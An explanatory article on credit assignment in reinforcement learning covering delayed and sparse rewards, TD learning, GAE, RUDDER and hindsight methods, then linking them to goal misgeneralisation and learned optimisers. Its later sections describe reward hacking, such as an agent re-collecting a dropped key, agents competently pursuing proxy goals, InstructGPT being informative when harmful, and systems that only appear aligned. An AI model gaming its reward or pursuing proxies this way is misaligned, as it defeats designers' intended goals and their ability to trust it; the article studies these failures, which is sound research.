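# Delayed and sparse rewards, credit assignment, and misgeneralised objectives in reinforcement learning

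## Delayed reward, credit assignment and learned objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and in many tasks the reward comes late. For example, a chess program may lose a game forty moves after the blunder that caused the loss. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later outcome, and researchers have treated it as a central difficulty of machine learning since the early 1960s.

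More recent research asks what trained agents end up pursuing. An agent can score well throughout training and then, when circumstances change, turn out to pursue something its designers never intended. Errors in credit assignment might contribute to this problem. If the credit for a late reward goes to the wrong action, or to something that merely happened along the way, the agent may come to pursue that thing for its own sake. This link is hard to test because the same behaviour can arise when the reward fits several goals equally well, or when a designer has substituted an easier reward for the true one.

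### A maze with keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment in a maze scattered with keys and locked chests. The agent collects a key by walking over it. When the agent reaches a chest with at least one key, the chest opens and one key is used up. The agent earns one point for each chest it opens and nothing for anything else.

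The state is everything about the maze at a given step that affects what can happen next: the walls, the agent's position, the remaining keys and chests, and the number of keys in the inventory. An action is a move in one of four directions. The policy is the rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters.

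The agent's task is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Most methods discount that sum. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step that the reward lies in the future:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the agent picks up a key at step 10 and opens a chest with it at step 30. With γ = 0.99, the point for the chest adds about 0.82 to the return from step 10. With γ = 0.9, the same point adds only about 0.12. The designer's choice of γ therefore determines how much a chest twenty steps away counts when the agent reaches the key.

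### The credit assignment problem

The agent opens the chest at step 30 and receives a single point. It needed the key to do so. Some of its turns brought it nearer to the chest, and others were detours. The last move came immediately before the reward but would have achieved nothing without the key. The single point does not indicate which of the thirty moves helped.

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1961) called this difficulty the credit-assignment problem, the name it still has. He asked whether a learner that won a game of chess after a million decisions could give each decision a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only where the decisions are largely independent of one another, and that machines built that way can solve only weak problems. As an example, he cited a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to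 write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a whole program worked, Friedberg's method strengthened the individual instructions in it. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took on the order of a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's explanation was that the method credited single instructions, when the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

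As a remedy, Minsky described a unit that learns which signals have tended to accompany reward, and then issues its own reward whenever those signals appear. In the maze, the unit would learn to give reward at keys. The machine could then learn from partial progress before the final result. But Minsky warned that with so much autonomy "the values of the system may drift to a non-adaptive condition". He made this remark in passing, with no experiment behind it, though it is close to researchers' current worry about learned objectives.

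*Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton's (1984) doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, focused on the version of the credit assignment problem that concerns time. (The other version, structural credit assignment, concerns which internal parts of the learner deserve the credit.) Sutton explored a learning system in which one component held the policy and the other, the critic, started with only a signal of failure and learned to supply a useful evaluation at every moment. Many current methods keep this division, with a critic that estimates the value of each state, meaning the return that the agent can expect from there.

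Suppose the critic estimates the value of standing next to a key at 0.5 and of holding it at 0.8. The agent steps onto the key and receives no reward. The temporal-difference error is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state. With γ = 0.99, this is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5, or about 0.29. Because the error is positive, training makes that step more likely in future. The agent therefore learns from picking up the key long before any chest opens. But if the critic overestimates the value of holding a key, picking one up gets too much credit.

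In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) found that the literature agrees on an informal notion of credit but not on a mathematical definition. They propose treating credit assignment as the problem of learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They illustrate this with a small task in which the agent makes several choices in a row and only the first determines whether it reaches the reward. A learner that assigned credit only by closeness in time to the reward would give the least credit to that first choice and more to the later ones, which have no effect.

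### Late, rare and noisy rewards

A delayed reward arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, and often consists of a single score at the end. A noisy reward varies for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. Rewards in long games tend to be both delayed and sparse, but either property can occur without the other.

Suppose an agent in a maze earns a point for every new square it enters, but receives each point twenty steps later. Reward arrives at nearly every step, but always late. If the agent instead faces ten thousand closed boxes, one of which holds a coin that gives immediate reward, then reward is extremely rare, but it is clear which action earned it. A row of chests that each give two points or none on the toss of a coin provides prompt and frequent but unreliable reward.

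The difficulties differ accordingly. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, separates exploration, which is the discovery of useful experience, from credit assignment, which is learning from the experience once the agent has it. The agent with the boxes has a problem of exploration and hardly any problem of credit. The agent whose points arrive twenty steps late has the reverse. With the coin-toss chests the cure is repetition, since over enough trials the luck averages out. (It would not average out if the chests paid too much for one kind of behaviour every time. An error of that sort is systematic, and more data only confirms it.)

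Real tasks usually combine these problems. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the feedback in most decision problems as noisy, delayed and containing little information about causes, which makes it hard to tell whether an outcome came from good decisions or luck. Combining the problems also makes experiments harder to interpret. If a researcher takes a game that awards points along the way and instead gives the whole total at the end, the reward becomes both later and rarer. If the agent then behaves differently, the researcher cannot tell from that experiment which change was responsible.

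### What a trained agent pursues

A system's learned objective is the goal that best explains its behaviour, including in situations it did not meet in training. Langosco and colleagues use "behavioral objective" for much the same thing, the reward that an agent appears to optimise. Researchers infer this objective from behaviour rather than from the network itself, and the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. In a maze with few keys and many chests, for example, an agent that pursues keys will take nearly the same path as one that pursues chests. Researchers need a different maze to tell the two apart, and even there a third goal that nobody thought of may explain the path just as well.

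The inference also does not require the network to have anything like a wish. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, and they state that the model need not represent the goal internally. In this sense, "the agent pursues keys" is a compact description of what the agent does across a range of mazes, and it is useful if it predicts what the agent will do in the next one.

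In goal misgeneralisation, as Langosco and colleagues define it, an agent earns low reward in an environment that differs from its training environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. The training reward was correct, and the agent keeps its skills. To make "capably" less subjective, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. Either an agent pursuing some reward produced it, or a device did, meaning a mechanism that follows a fixed rule and has no goal. Misgeneralisation requires that the first explanation fit better on average and that the intended reward be low.

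Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a small grid. One policy kept walking to the square where the goal had been during training, although the goal had moved, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another had memorised a single route and moved at random once it left that route, and its probability of being an agent was about 0.07. The definition can therefore separate the two kinds of failure, at least on a grid small enough for the calculation to be feasible. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a prior over all the goals an agent might have, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow. In their larger environments, they instead proposed a plausible goal and checked the behaviour against it.

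Shah and colleagues describe a single agent that fails in both ways. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes, gaining reward for the correct next sphere and losing reward for a wrong one. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters substituted a bot that always takes a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It steered competently around the obstacles but collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the behaviour fits "follow your partner" far better than "visit the spheres in order". When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it failed through incompetence, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. The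 competent failure resulted in a lower total reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a total of 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the wrong bot ended well below zero.

Reward hacking is a different fault, in which the reward itself is flawed and the agent earns a lot of it in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose the designer of the maze had rewarded the agent for each key it picked up, reasoning that keys lead to chests, but had overlooked that the agent could drop a key and pick it up again. An agent that did this for the whole episode would get a very high score without opening any chests. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a badly specified reward does well on that reward, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised does poorly on the reward used to train it.

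The boundary between goal misgeneralisation and incompetence is less clear. Shah and colleagues, unlike Langosco and colleagues, require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, or become capable with a little tuning. This condition matters a good deal when rewards are delayed, because poor credit assignment could easily produce an agent that gathers keys because it never learned how chests work. Under the stricter definition, that agent lacks a skill and its goal has not misgeneralised, but an observer who saw only the key-gathering might think it had.

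### Human ratings as the reward

For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer to a question, nobody can write the reward down as a rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgements instead. For language models, people usually choose the better of two answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns from many of these comparisons to score any answer, so that the difference between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, which is now the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. In the common form of the method, the reward model scores only the finished answer, so several hundred words receive a single score.

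Ratings can therefore be sparse, and they are noisy because people disagree and make mistakes. They can also come too late or too early. Someone who trains an agent live, pressing a button as it moves, reacts a moment after the action they are rating. People who rate advice usually do so before anyone has followed it, and so before the outcome that should determine the rating is known.

Language models trained on ratings can end up with unintended objectives. Shah and colleagues include InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, among their examples of goal misgeneralisation. The intended goal was to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model's behaviour fits a goal of being informative even when the information is harmful. The example doesn't establish the cause. The ratings may have been wrong or badly timed, or they may have been good but never covered cases where being informative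 conflicts with being harmless.

Does late or rare reward change which objective an agent learns, or only how long it takes to learn one? Do late or noisy ratings from people have the same effect? To show that timing or noise changes the objective, a study must find an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective, rather than one that only learns slowly or plays badly, and must show that the late, rare or unreliable signal was the cause.

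## Theory: what delay and sparsity do to the learning signal

Training changes the policy network after each batch of episodes, an episode being one run of the task from start to finish. Methods that train the policy directly usually make the change with a rule of this form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

θ stands for the parameters of the network, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in state s_t. The term beginning with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make this action more likely. The learning rate α is a small positive number that scales the move. Training makes the action more likely if the credit Ψ_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists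 several quantities that can serve as Ψ_t, from the total reward of an episode to the temporal-difference (TD) error of a single step. The effect of delay depends on which one the designer chooses.

### Whole-episode returns

The simplest choice is to wait until the episode ends and set

$$\Psi_t = G_t - b(s_t)$$

where G_t is the return from step t onward and b(s_t) is a baseline, usually the average return from that state. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged but reduces its noise. Researchers call such methods Monte Carlo methods, because they average random samples, and the basic version is REINFORCE. Without discounting, the estimates are unbiased: over many episodes, the average update points in the direction that really does raise the expected return. Delay does not affect this. A chest that the agent opens two thousand steps after taking the key still counts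 in full towards the return from the key.

The learning signal is noisy because every move before the chest in a successful episode gets credit for the same point, including the detours. Detours are about as common in failures as in successes, so the credit for them cancels out, but only over many episodes.

The number of episodes needed to detect an action's effect can grow in proportion to the number of noisy rewards that follow it. Suppose an action adds exactly 1 to the return compared with its alternative, and T later rewards each add independent noise with a variance of 1. A single return then has a variance of T. If the agent tries each action in n episodes, the difference between the two average returns has a standard error of √(2T/n). For a difference of 1 to be two standard errors from zero, n must be 8T. With T = 100, the agent needs 800 episodes of each action, and with T = 1,000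 it needs 8,000. These figures are for a single decision. In a real task the agent makes many decisions per episode, and its later choices, which are partly random, add noise to the returns it uses to evaluate earlier ones.

Sparse reward causes a different problem, because it gives the agent few successes to learn from. If an untrained agent opens a chest in only one episode out of 1,000, the other 999 returns are zero and the parameters barely change. A critic does not help at this stage, because there is no reward from which to correct its estimates. Even when successes start to come, a few are not enough to show which choices mattered. If each episode also contains 100 two-way choices that have no effect, and the agent makes them at random, about six of them will have gone the same way in all of the first five successes by chance (100 × 2 × ½⁵). The agent cannot distinguish these six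 from the choices that mattered on the basis of those successes alone.

### Temporal-difference learning with a critic

A critic lets the agent learn before the episode ends. After each step, the critic corrects its estimate V of the old state's value by a fraction of the TD error δ:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\, \delta_t$$

Here r_t is the reward that follows action a_t, γ is the discount factor, and α is again a learning rate. The policy update uses the same error as its credit, so Ψ_t = δ_t. The critic learns one estimate from another, which is called bootstrapping.

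Suppose a chest worth 10 points stands ten steps from its key, and its lock jams one time in five. With γ = 0.99, holding the key is worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 7.24. Standing beside the key is worth only 4.0, because the agent still walks past it almost half the time and then earns nothing. When the agent picks the key up, the TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 7.24 − 4.0, or about +3.2. This positive error reinforces going to the key before any reward has arrived.

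If the critic's estimates are right, taking the key raises the expected return by about 3.2, so this credit is correct. It is also much less noisy than a whole-episode return, because it is 3.2 whether or not the lock jams later in that episode.

But this credit is accurate only if the critic's value estimates are. Suppose every lock has rusted shut and the critic has not yet learned this. Picking up the key still produces an error of +3.2. At the chest, the critic predicted 8 points and the agent gets none, so one-step TD learning assigns an error of −8 to the last move. The lower value at the chest then spreads back to the key, state by state, over further episodes.

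Delay slows this process. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (*RUDDER*, 2018) analysed a task in which all estimates start at zero and a single reward arrives at the end. The estimate for a state i steps before the end cannot change until i further episodes have passed, and its first change is α^(i+1) times the reward. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and i = 10, that is one hundred-billionth of the reward. They conclude that the number of updates needed to correct the critic grows exponentially with the delay.

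Judging by the first change alone somewhat overstates the difficulty, because later episodes keep adding to it. If the agent follows the same path every time, that estimate reaches half its final value after a little over 100 episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown is milder in this case. For a fixed path and a fixed learning rate, they cite a "superquadratic" result, meaning growth faster than the square of the delay. Their exponential claim applies to agents whose paths vary from episode to episode.

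### Eligibility traces and generalised advantage estimation

One way to speed up the critic is to let each TD error correct many earlier states at once. An eligibility trace e(s) records how recently the agent visited state s:

$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s = s_t], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\, \delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when s is the current state and 0 otherwise. The new parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the trace fades. A state that the agent visited k steps ago gets a share (γλ)^k of the error. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, that share is about 10% after 20 steps and about one part in 100,000 after 100 steps. Traces therefore carry credit back within a single episode, but the credit still shrinks exponentially with delay.

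Schulman and colleagues apply the same idea to the credit that the policy receives. They start from an estimate of the advantage that uses k actual rewards and then relies on the critic for the rest:

$$\hat{A}^{(k)}_t = \left( \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} \right) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages these estimates over all values of k, with weights that fall by a factor of λ each time k rises by one. The average reduces to a simple sum of TD errors:

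$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0, only the immediate TD error remains. At λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel, leaving the discounted return minus V(s_t).

The rusted locks show how much the credit depends on λ. The table gives the credit for each of the two options the agent has when it is beside the key, under the critic's old estimates. Neither option leads to any reward now that the locks have rusted, so a correct signal would favour neither.

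| λ | Credit for taking the key | Credit for walking past it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.2 | −4.0 |
| 0.9 | +0.9 | −4.0 |
| 0.95 | −0.9 | −4.0 |
| 1 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

As λ rises, more of the later negative prediction error is assigned to the decision to take the key. But at λ = 0.95 training still favours the key by about 3 points, and the preference disappears only at λ = 1, where the noise is greatest.

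In practice, intermediate values tend to work best. When Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk, they got the best results with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. They found that λ = 0 led to too much bias and poor performance. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) reports that low values of λ gave fast initial progress, while high values gave better final performance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 0.95 as a common starting point.

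With γ = 0.99, this setting gives most of the weight to TD errors within about 17 steps of an action, since 1/(1 − γλ) is about 17. A reward much further away can affect learning almost entirely through the critic. The walking robot earned reward for its speed at every step, so the best λ for that task may be too low for one where the only reward comes at the end.

### What discounting does

At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that lies 1,000 steps away is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ now, or about 0.004. An immediate reward of 0.01 is worth more than twice as much, so an agent that learned perfectly would take the 0.01 if it had to choose between them. The result is very sensitive to γ. At 0.991 the distant reward is worth slightly more than 0.01, and at 0.999 it is worth about 37.

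Whether this is an error depends on what the designer wanted. If sooner really is better, the discount is part of the goal. Schulman and colleagues instead treat the plain sum of rewards as the goal and γ as a device for reducing noise. They describe the effect of an action by how much it changes the expected reward l steps later:

$$\chi(l) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t]$$

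The advantage is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by γ^l. Discounting does little harm if an action's effects die out within about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Effects that come much later almost drop out of the sum. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, describe discounting as a rule of thumb for assigning credit, in which each reward reinforces earlier actions according to how close they were in time. (The choice of γ matters in the same way when the reward comes from a person watching the agent.)

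Discounting reduces noise, but this mainly helps the agent learn about actions whose effects come soon. In the earlier calculation with 100 noisy rewards, the agent needed 800 episodes of each action. With a discount factor of 0.99, it needs about 340 if the action's effect is immediate. If the effect comes with the last of the 100 rewards, it needs about 2,550, because discounting shrinks the effect more than the noise.

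### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain the trade-off between noise and bias by asking where the variance of a return comes from. Let q(s, a) be the expected return after action a in state s, and let s′ and a′ be the next state and action. The variance of the return is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[r] + \gamma^2 \left( \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(s',a')] + \mathrm{Var}[q(s',a')] \right)$$

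Var[r] is the noise in the immediate reward. The last term is the uncertainty about where the agent goes next and what it does there. The middle term is the variance of the return from that point on, so a noisy reward at the end of an episode raises the variance of the estimate for every earlier state that leads to it. The number of these states can grow exponentially with the delay.

One-step TD learning has no middle term, because it replaces the rest of the episode with the critic's current estimate q̂. But this introduces a bias equal to γ times the average error of q̂ at the next step. When the reward comes late, the bias lasts a long time, because correct information has to propagate back through every state in between.

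Their remedy, also called RUDDER, removes the delay itself. A network with a memory reads through the episode and predicts the final return at every step. Each step then receives, as its new reward, the change in the prediction:

$$r^{\text{new}}_t = q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

In the maze with working locks, the agent's chance of opening the chest rises from about 45% to 80% when it takes the key. If opening the chest earns 10 points, RUDDER would move about 3.5 of them to that moment. If the predictions are exact, the expected future reward is zero after this redistribution, so an action's value can be estimated by averaging its immediate rewards.

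The predictions are never exact, so the method adds a correction that keeps the episode's total equal to the original return. The best policies therefore remain the best even when the network predicts badly, but this guarantee does not extend to the signal that a partly trained agent receives. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method may introduce "disturbing spurious reward signals". They also describe a problem they call explaining away. If the last state already displays everything that earned the reward, the network can predict the return from that state alone, and the earlier actions get no credit. They try to prevent this by giving the network the differences between successive states.

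The RUDDER paper tested its method on small tasks designed to defeat older ones. In one, an agent moves on a grid containing a time bomb. If it visits the bomb, it has a one-half probability of receiving 1,000 points at the end of the episode. Each step towards the bomb brings a small immediate penalty, and each step away a small immediate reward. RUDDER learned to go to the bomb significantly faster than Monte Carlo and TD methods at every delay tested, and its lead over TD learning with traces grew exponentially with the delay. Speed was measured as the time the agent needed to reach 90% of the best possible return. The result therefore shows that delay slows learning when a more immediate reward favours the opposite behaviour, but not that the slower methods would have settled permanently on avoiding the bomb. On 52 Atari video games, RUDDER's advantage over a standard policy gradient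 method was smaller. It learned faster on 32 games and finished with a higher average score on 29.

### Credit in hindsight

A critic predicts what an action will lead to. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) instead started from the outcome and asked how relevant an earlier action was, given that the agent reached a certain state. They argued that whole-episode returns are noisy, that critics go wrong when different states look alike, and that traces use closeness in time as a substitute for relevance. They also argued that, with existing methods, the agent learns about an action only from episodes in which it took that action.

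Their method compares two probabilities. One is π(a | s_t), the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s_t. The other is h(a | s_t, s_{t+k}), the probability that the agent chose a, given that it was in state s_{t+k} k steps later. The later reward then contributes the following credit to action a:

$$\left( \frac{h(a \mid s_t, s_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s_t)} - 1 \right) \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

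Suppose the agent takes the key in half of all episodes and takes it in every episode that ends at an open chest. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so taking the key gets credit for the whole discounted reward. Suppose the agent also turns left at the first junction in half of all episodes and in half of the successful ones. The ratio for the turn is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so it gets no credit, however close to the reward it came.

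Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a delayed effect in one experiment. The agent makes a single choice, then passes through several states that look identical whichever option it took. The choice leads to a reward or a penalty only in the last state. An agent whose critic had to estimate values in the identical states could not learn the task, because the critic gave both branches the same value. An agent using whole-episode returns solved it, but performance fell as the experimenters added noise to the rewards in the middle. The hindsight method based on states performed best under this noise. A variant based on the total return did no better than the ordinary method, since it had to model the noise. The tasks were tiny, and the researchers left larger networks to future work.

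Meulemans and colleagues found a flaw that appears when states are detailed. If every route through a maze leaves the agent in a slightly different final state, the exact route can be inferred from that state. Each action on the route is then certain given the final state, so the ratio credits all of them, including detours. They prove that when every sequence of actions leads to its own state, the method becomes identical to REINFORCE and just as noisy. Camera images come close to meeting this condition.

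They start from the reward instead of the state, so the credit for an action depends on how much more likely it made this reward than the policy's average behaviour would have. In a task where the agent must pick up a key and later open a door, their method continued to perform well as the distance between the two grew, while state-based hindsight and the other methods got worse. The estimates are unbiased if the probabilities behind them are correct, but in practice a network has to learn those probabilities. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) lists learning them efficiently from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) is largely an attempt to make the ratio stable enough to use. *TreeHCA* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents.

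*Contrastive Retrospection*, by Sun, Yang and colleagues, compares successful episodes with failed ones instead of using these probabilities. A network learns to recognise features that are present in the successes but missing from the failures, and the agent gets extra reward whenever it encounters one of these features. In one test, the agent picks up either a flat object or a round one, waits in an empty room, and then needs something flat to stand on to reach an orange. A standard policy gradient method failed, while the contrastive method came close to the maximum reward.

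But such a comparison will pick out any feature that distinguishes successes from failures, whether or not it caused the successes. With few successes, some of these features will be coincidences, like the six irrelevant choices in the earlier example. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reward can also change which policy is best. They give a second formula that provably avoids this, but used the simpler one in most of their experiments because both worked well.

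### Errors that more data removes, and errors that remain

Some of these distortions are temporary. A TD estimate is a running average in which each new sample has weight α, and *RUDDER* shows that a fraction (1 − α)^n of the initial error remains after n samples. With α = 0.1, less than 1% is left after 44 samples, provided that the samples are correct. For a state far from the reward, they become correct only after the estimates for the states that follow it have been corrected in the same way. If the critic can distinguish all the states and the agent keeps visiting them, the estimates will therefore eventually recover from a bad start, and the key in the maze with the rusted locks will lose its false value.

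Noise in whole-episode returns also averages out, as do the undeserved credits that state-based hindsight gives to detours. But a fixed learning rate α leaves some noise. If a single sample has variance σ², the variance of the running average settles at σ²α/(2 − α), which is σ²/19 for α = 0.1. To reduce it further, the designer has to lower the learning rate or average over larger batches.

Other errors remain no matter how much data the agent collects. Discounting causes one if the designer cares about the plain sum of rewards, since even a perfect critic would undervalue the distant chest. Another arises when the critic cannot distinguish states that differ in value. If it receives only camera images of the maze that do not show the inventory, it gives a corridor the same average value whether or not the agent holds a key, and more episodes only make that average more precise. With λ =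 1 this error does no lasting harm, because the later value estimates cancel out of the credit. With any lower λ it can push the policy in the wrong direction indefinitely. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise because, even with unlimited samples, it can prevent an algorithm from converging or lead it to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

More data also helps only if it includes episodes both with and without the behaviour in question. An agent that happened to spin round before its first few successes may learn to spin in every episode. The average return with the spin is then the same as the overall average return, so the spin's advantage is zero, and training neither strengthens nor removes the habit. Only exploration, or a penalty for spinning, would supply the missing evidence.

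## Theory: how a distorted signal could produce a wrong objective

Distorted credit leads to a wrong objective only under further assumptions. It may produce only a useless habit, such as spinning round before every success, which few people would call the agent's objective. An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong thing when its credit assignment works perfectly, so any account that links distorted credit to a wrong objective has to rule out other explanations.

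### Three routes to a wrong objective

A designer might train an agent to open chests, then find that in a new maze with plenty of keys, it walks past chests it could open and collects every key first. This behaviour could arise in at least three ways.

One possible cause of a wrong objective is underdetermination. In the training mazes, pursuing keys and pursuing chests earned almost the same reward, and training compares policies only by the reward they earn. If something else favours keys, for example because the network can represent them more simply, the agent may learn to pursue keys even if every action received the correct credit.

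Misplaced credit would produce a wrong objective under different conditions. The credit assignment method must give picking up keys too much credit. The excess credit must strengthen a general tendency to seek keys, not just a particular sequence of moves. Training must end, or the agent must stop exploring, before further experience corrects the error. The agent then pursues keys even though better use of experience from the same mazes would have taught it a different objective.

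With a substitute reward, the fault lies in what the designer chooses to reward. Suppose chests open too late or too rarely for the agent to learn from them, so the designer adds a tenth of a point for each key. The agent can collect more keys than it needs to open chests, and it learns to do so, though its credit assignment and generalisation may both be working correctly. A learned component, such as Minsky's unit that issues its own reward, can also supply the substitute.

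All three explanations predict the same behaviour in the new maze, so a researcher has to retrain the agent under changed conditions to tell them apart. The table shows how each change is expected to affect the agent's key-gathering.

| Change to the training | Underdetermination | Misplaced credit | Substitute reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use exact credit instead of estimated credit | Continues | Stops | Continues |
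| Add mazes in which surplus keys are useless | Declines | Declines if the credit method registers the difference | Continues while keys still pay |
| Pay for chests only | No change, because this was already the reward | No change, because this was already the reward | Stops |

These tests can use exact credit only in small simulations, where the researcher can return to the same state and try each action many times. The agents being compared should learn from the same episodes, because the credit method affects what an agent explores. If the designer rewards only chests, the reward is sparse again, and an agent may not hoard keys simply because it has learned nothing.

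Some cases fit two descriptions. If a designer cares about the plain sum of rewards but trains with γ = 0.9, one researcher might say the discount misplaces credit, while another might say the designer replaced the real goal with one that gives less weight to later rewards. The result of the exact-credit test then depends on whether the researcher includes the discount in the calculation.

### Proxies that are only a means

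Much of the theoretical discussion goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper is about trained systems that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for actions that score well on some objective. Training has a base objective, such as the reward, while the learned optimiser has an objective of its own, which the designers cannot set directly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *The Inner Alignment Problem*, their own online version of one section, write the relationship as

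$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

Training chooses the parameters θ by how well the resulting policy π_θ scores on the base objective O_base. The learned objective O_mesa affects this score only through the policy, so training cannot select between two learned objectives that produce the same behaviour.

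Pursuing a proxy can advance the base objective, or pursuing the base objective can advance the proxy. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system "side-effect aligned" in the first case, and gives the example of a robot whose objective is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well in training, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep again. The paper calls a system "instrumentally aligned" in the second case, and its example is a robot whose objective is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training this robot cleans floors because that is the easiest way to get dust, but later it may empty a potted plant instead. The terms are easy to misread because, in instrumental alignment, the designer's objective is the means and the proxy is the end.

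In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that pursues button presses and an agent that pursues light will both press as often as they can. But the reward arrives only when the lamp lights up, so its timing shows that it depends on the lamp and not the button press. The delay therefore adds information about the intended objective, and the timing would not provide this information if the lamp came on at once.

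Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may fail to use this information, because training selects the agent only by its output. Better credit assignment would not solve the problem. Once a critic has learned the connection, pressing the button produces a positive TD error, and the lamp lighting produces none because the critic already expects the reward by then. This credit is correct, since the press did earn the reward, but it does not determine whether the agent will keep pressing after someone removes the bulb.

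They also suggest that proxies save computation. An agent that valued only a distant outcome would have to work out how each decision affects it. In their extreme example, a child who cares only about spreading its genes could learn not to stub its toe only by realising that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't have to work this out. Training may favour agents that value useful proxies directly, as long as the link between proxy and outcome is stable, because they can use more of their computation for planning. A long delay would plausibly strengthen this effect if it made the chain of causes longer. But this argument is that several objectives fit the training signal and training favours those that take less computation to pursue, which doesn't require any credit to be misassigned.

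Hubinger and colleagues also expect proxies to develop early. To pursue a proxy, an agent needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective through the proxy, it also needs a model of how the proxy affects that objective, and this second model is useless until the agent can influence the proxy. Training that improves one part at a time would therefore tend to produce an agent that pursues proxies competently and might become aligned later. They call this argument informal and say there is no complete theory of when a learned optimiser will only appear aligned.

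Language models may develop in a different order. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that these models first train on a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. This makes such concepts more likely to shape their motivations, though a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues against disputing the 2019 paper premise by premise. It treats the paper's arguments as illustrations and says researchers still do not know how to rule out misaligned optimisers even when those premises fail. That is a reason for caution, but it has little bearing on whether delayed rewards contribute to the problem.

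### Do denser proxies have an advantage?

Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak because most real tasks meet them. Whether an agent learns the proxy then depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

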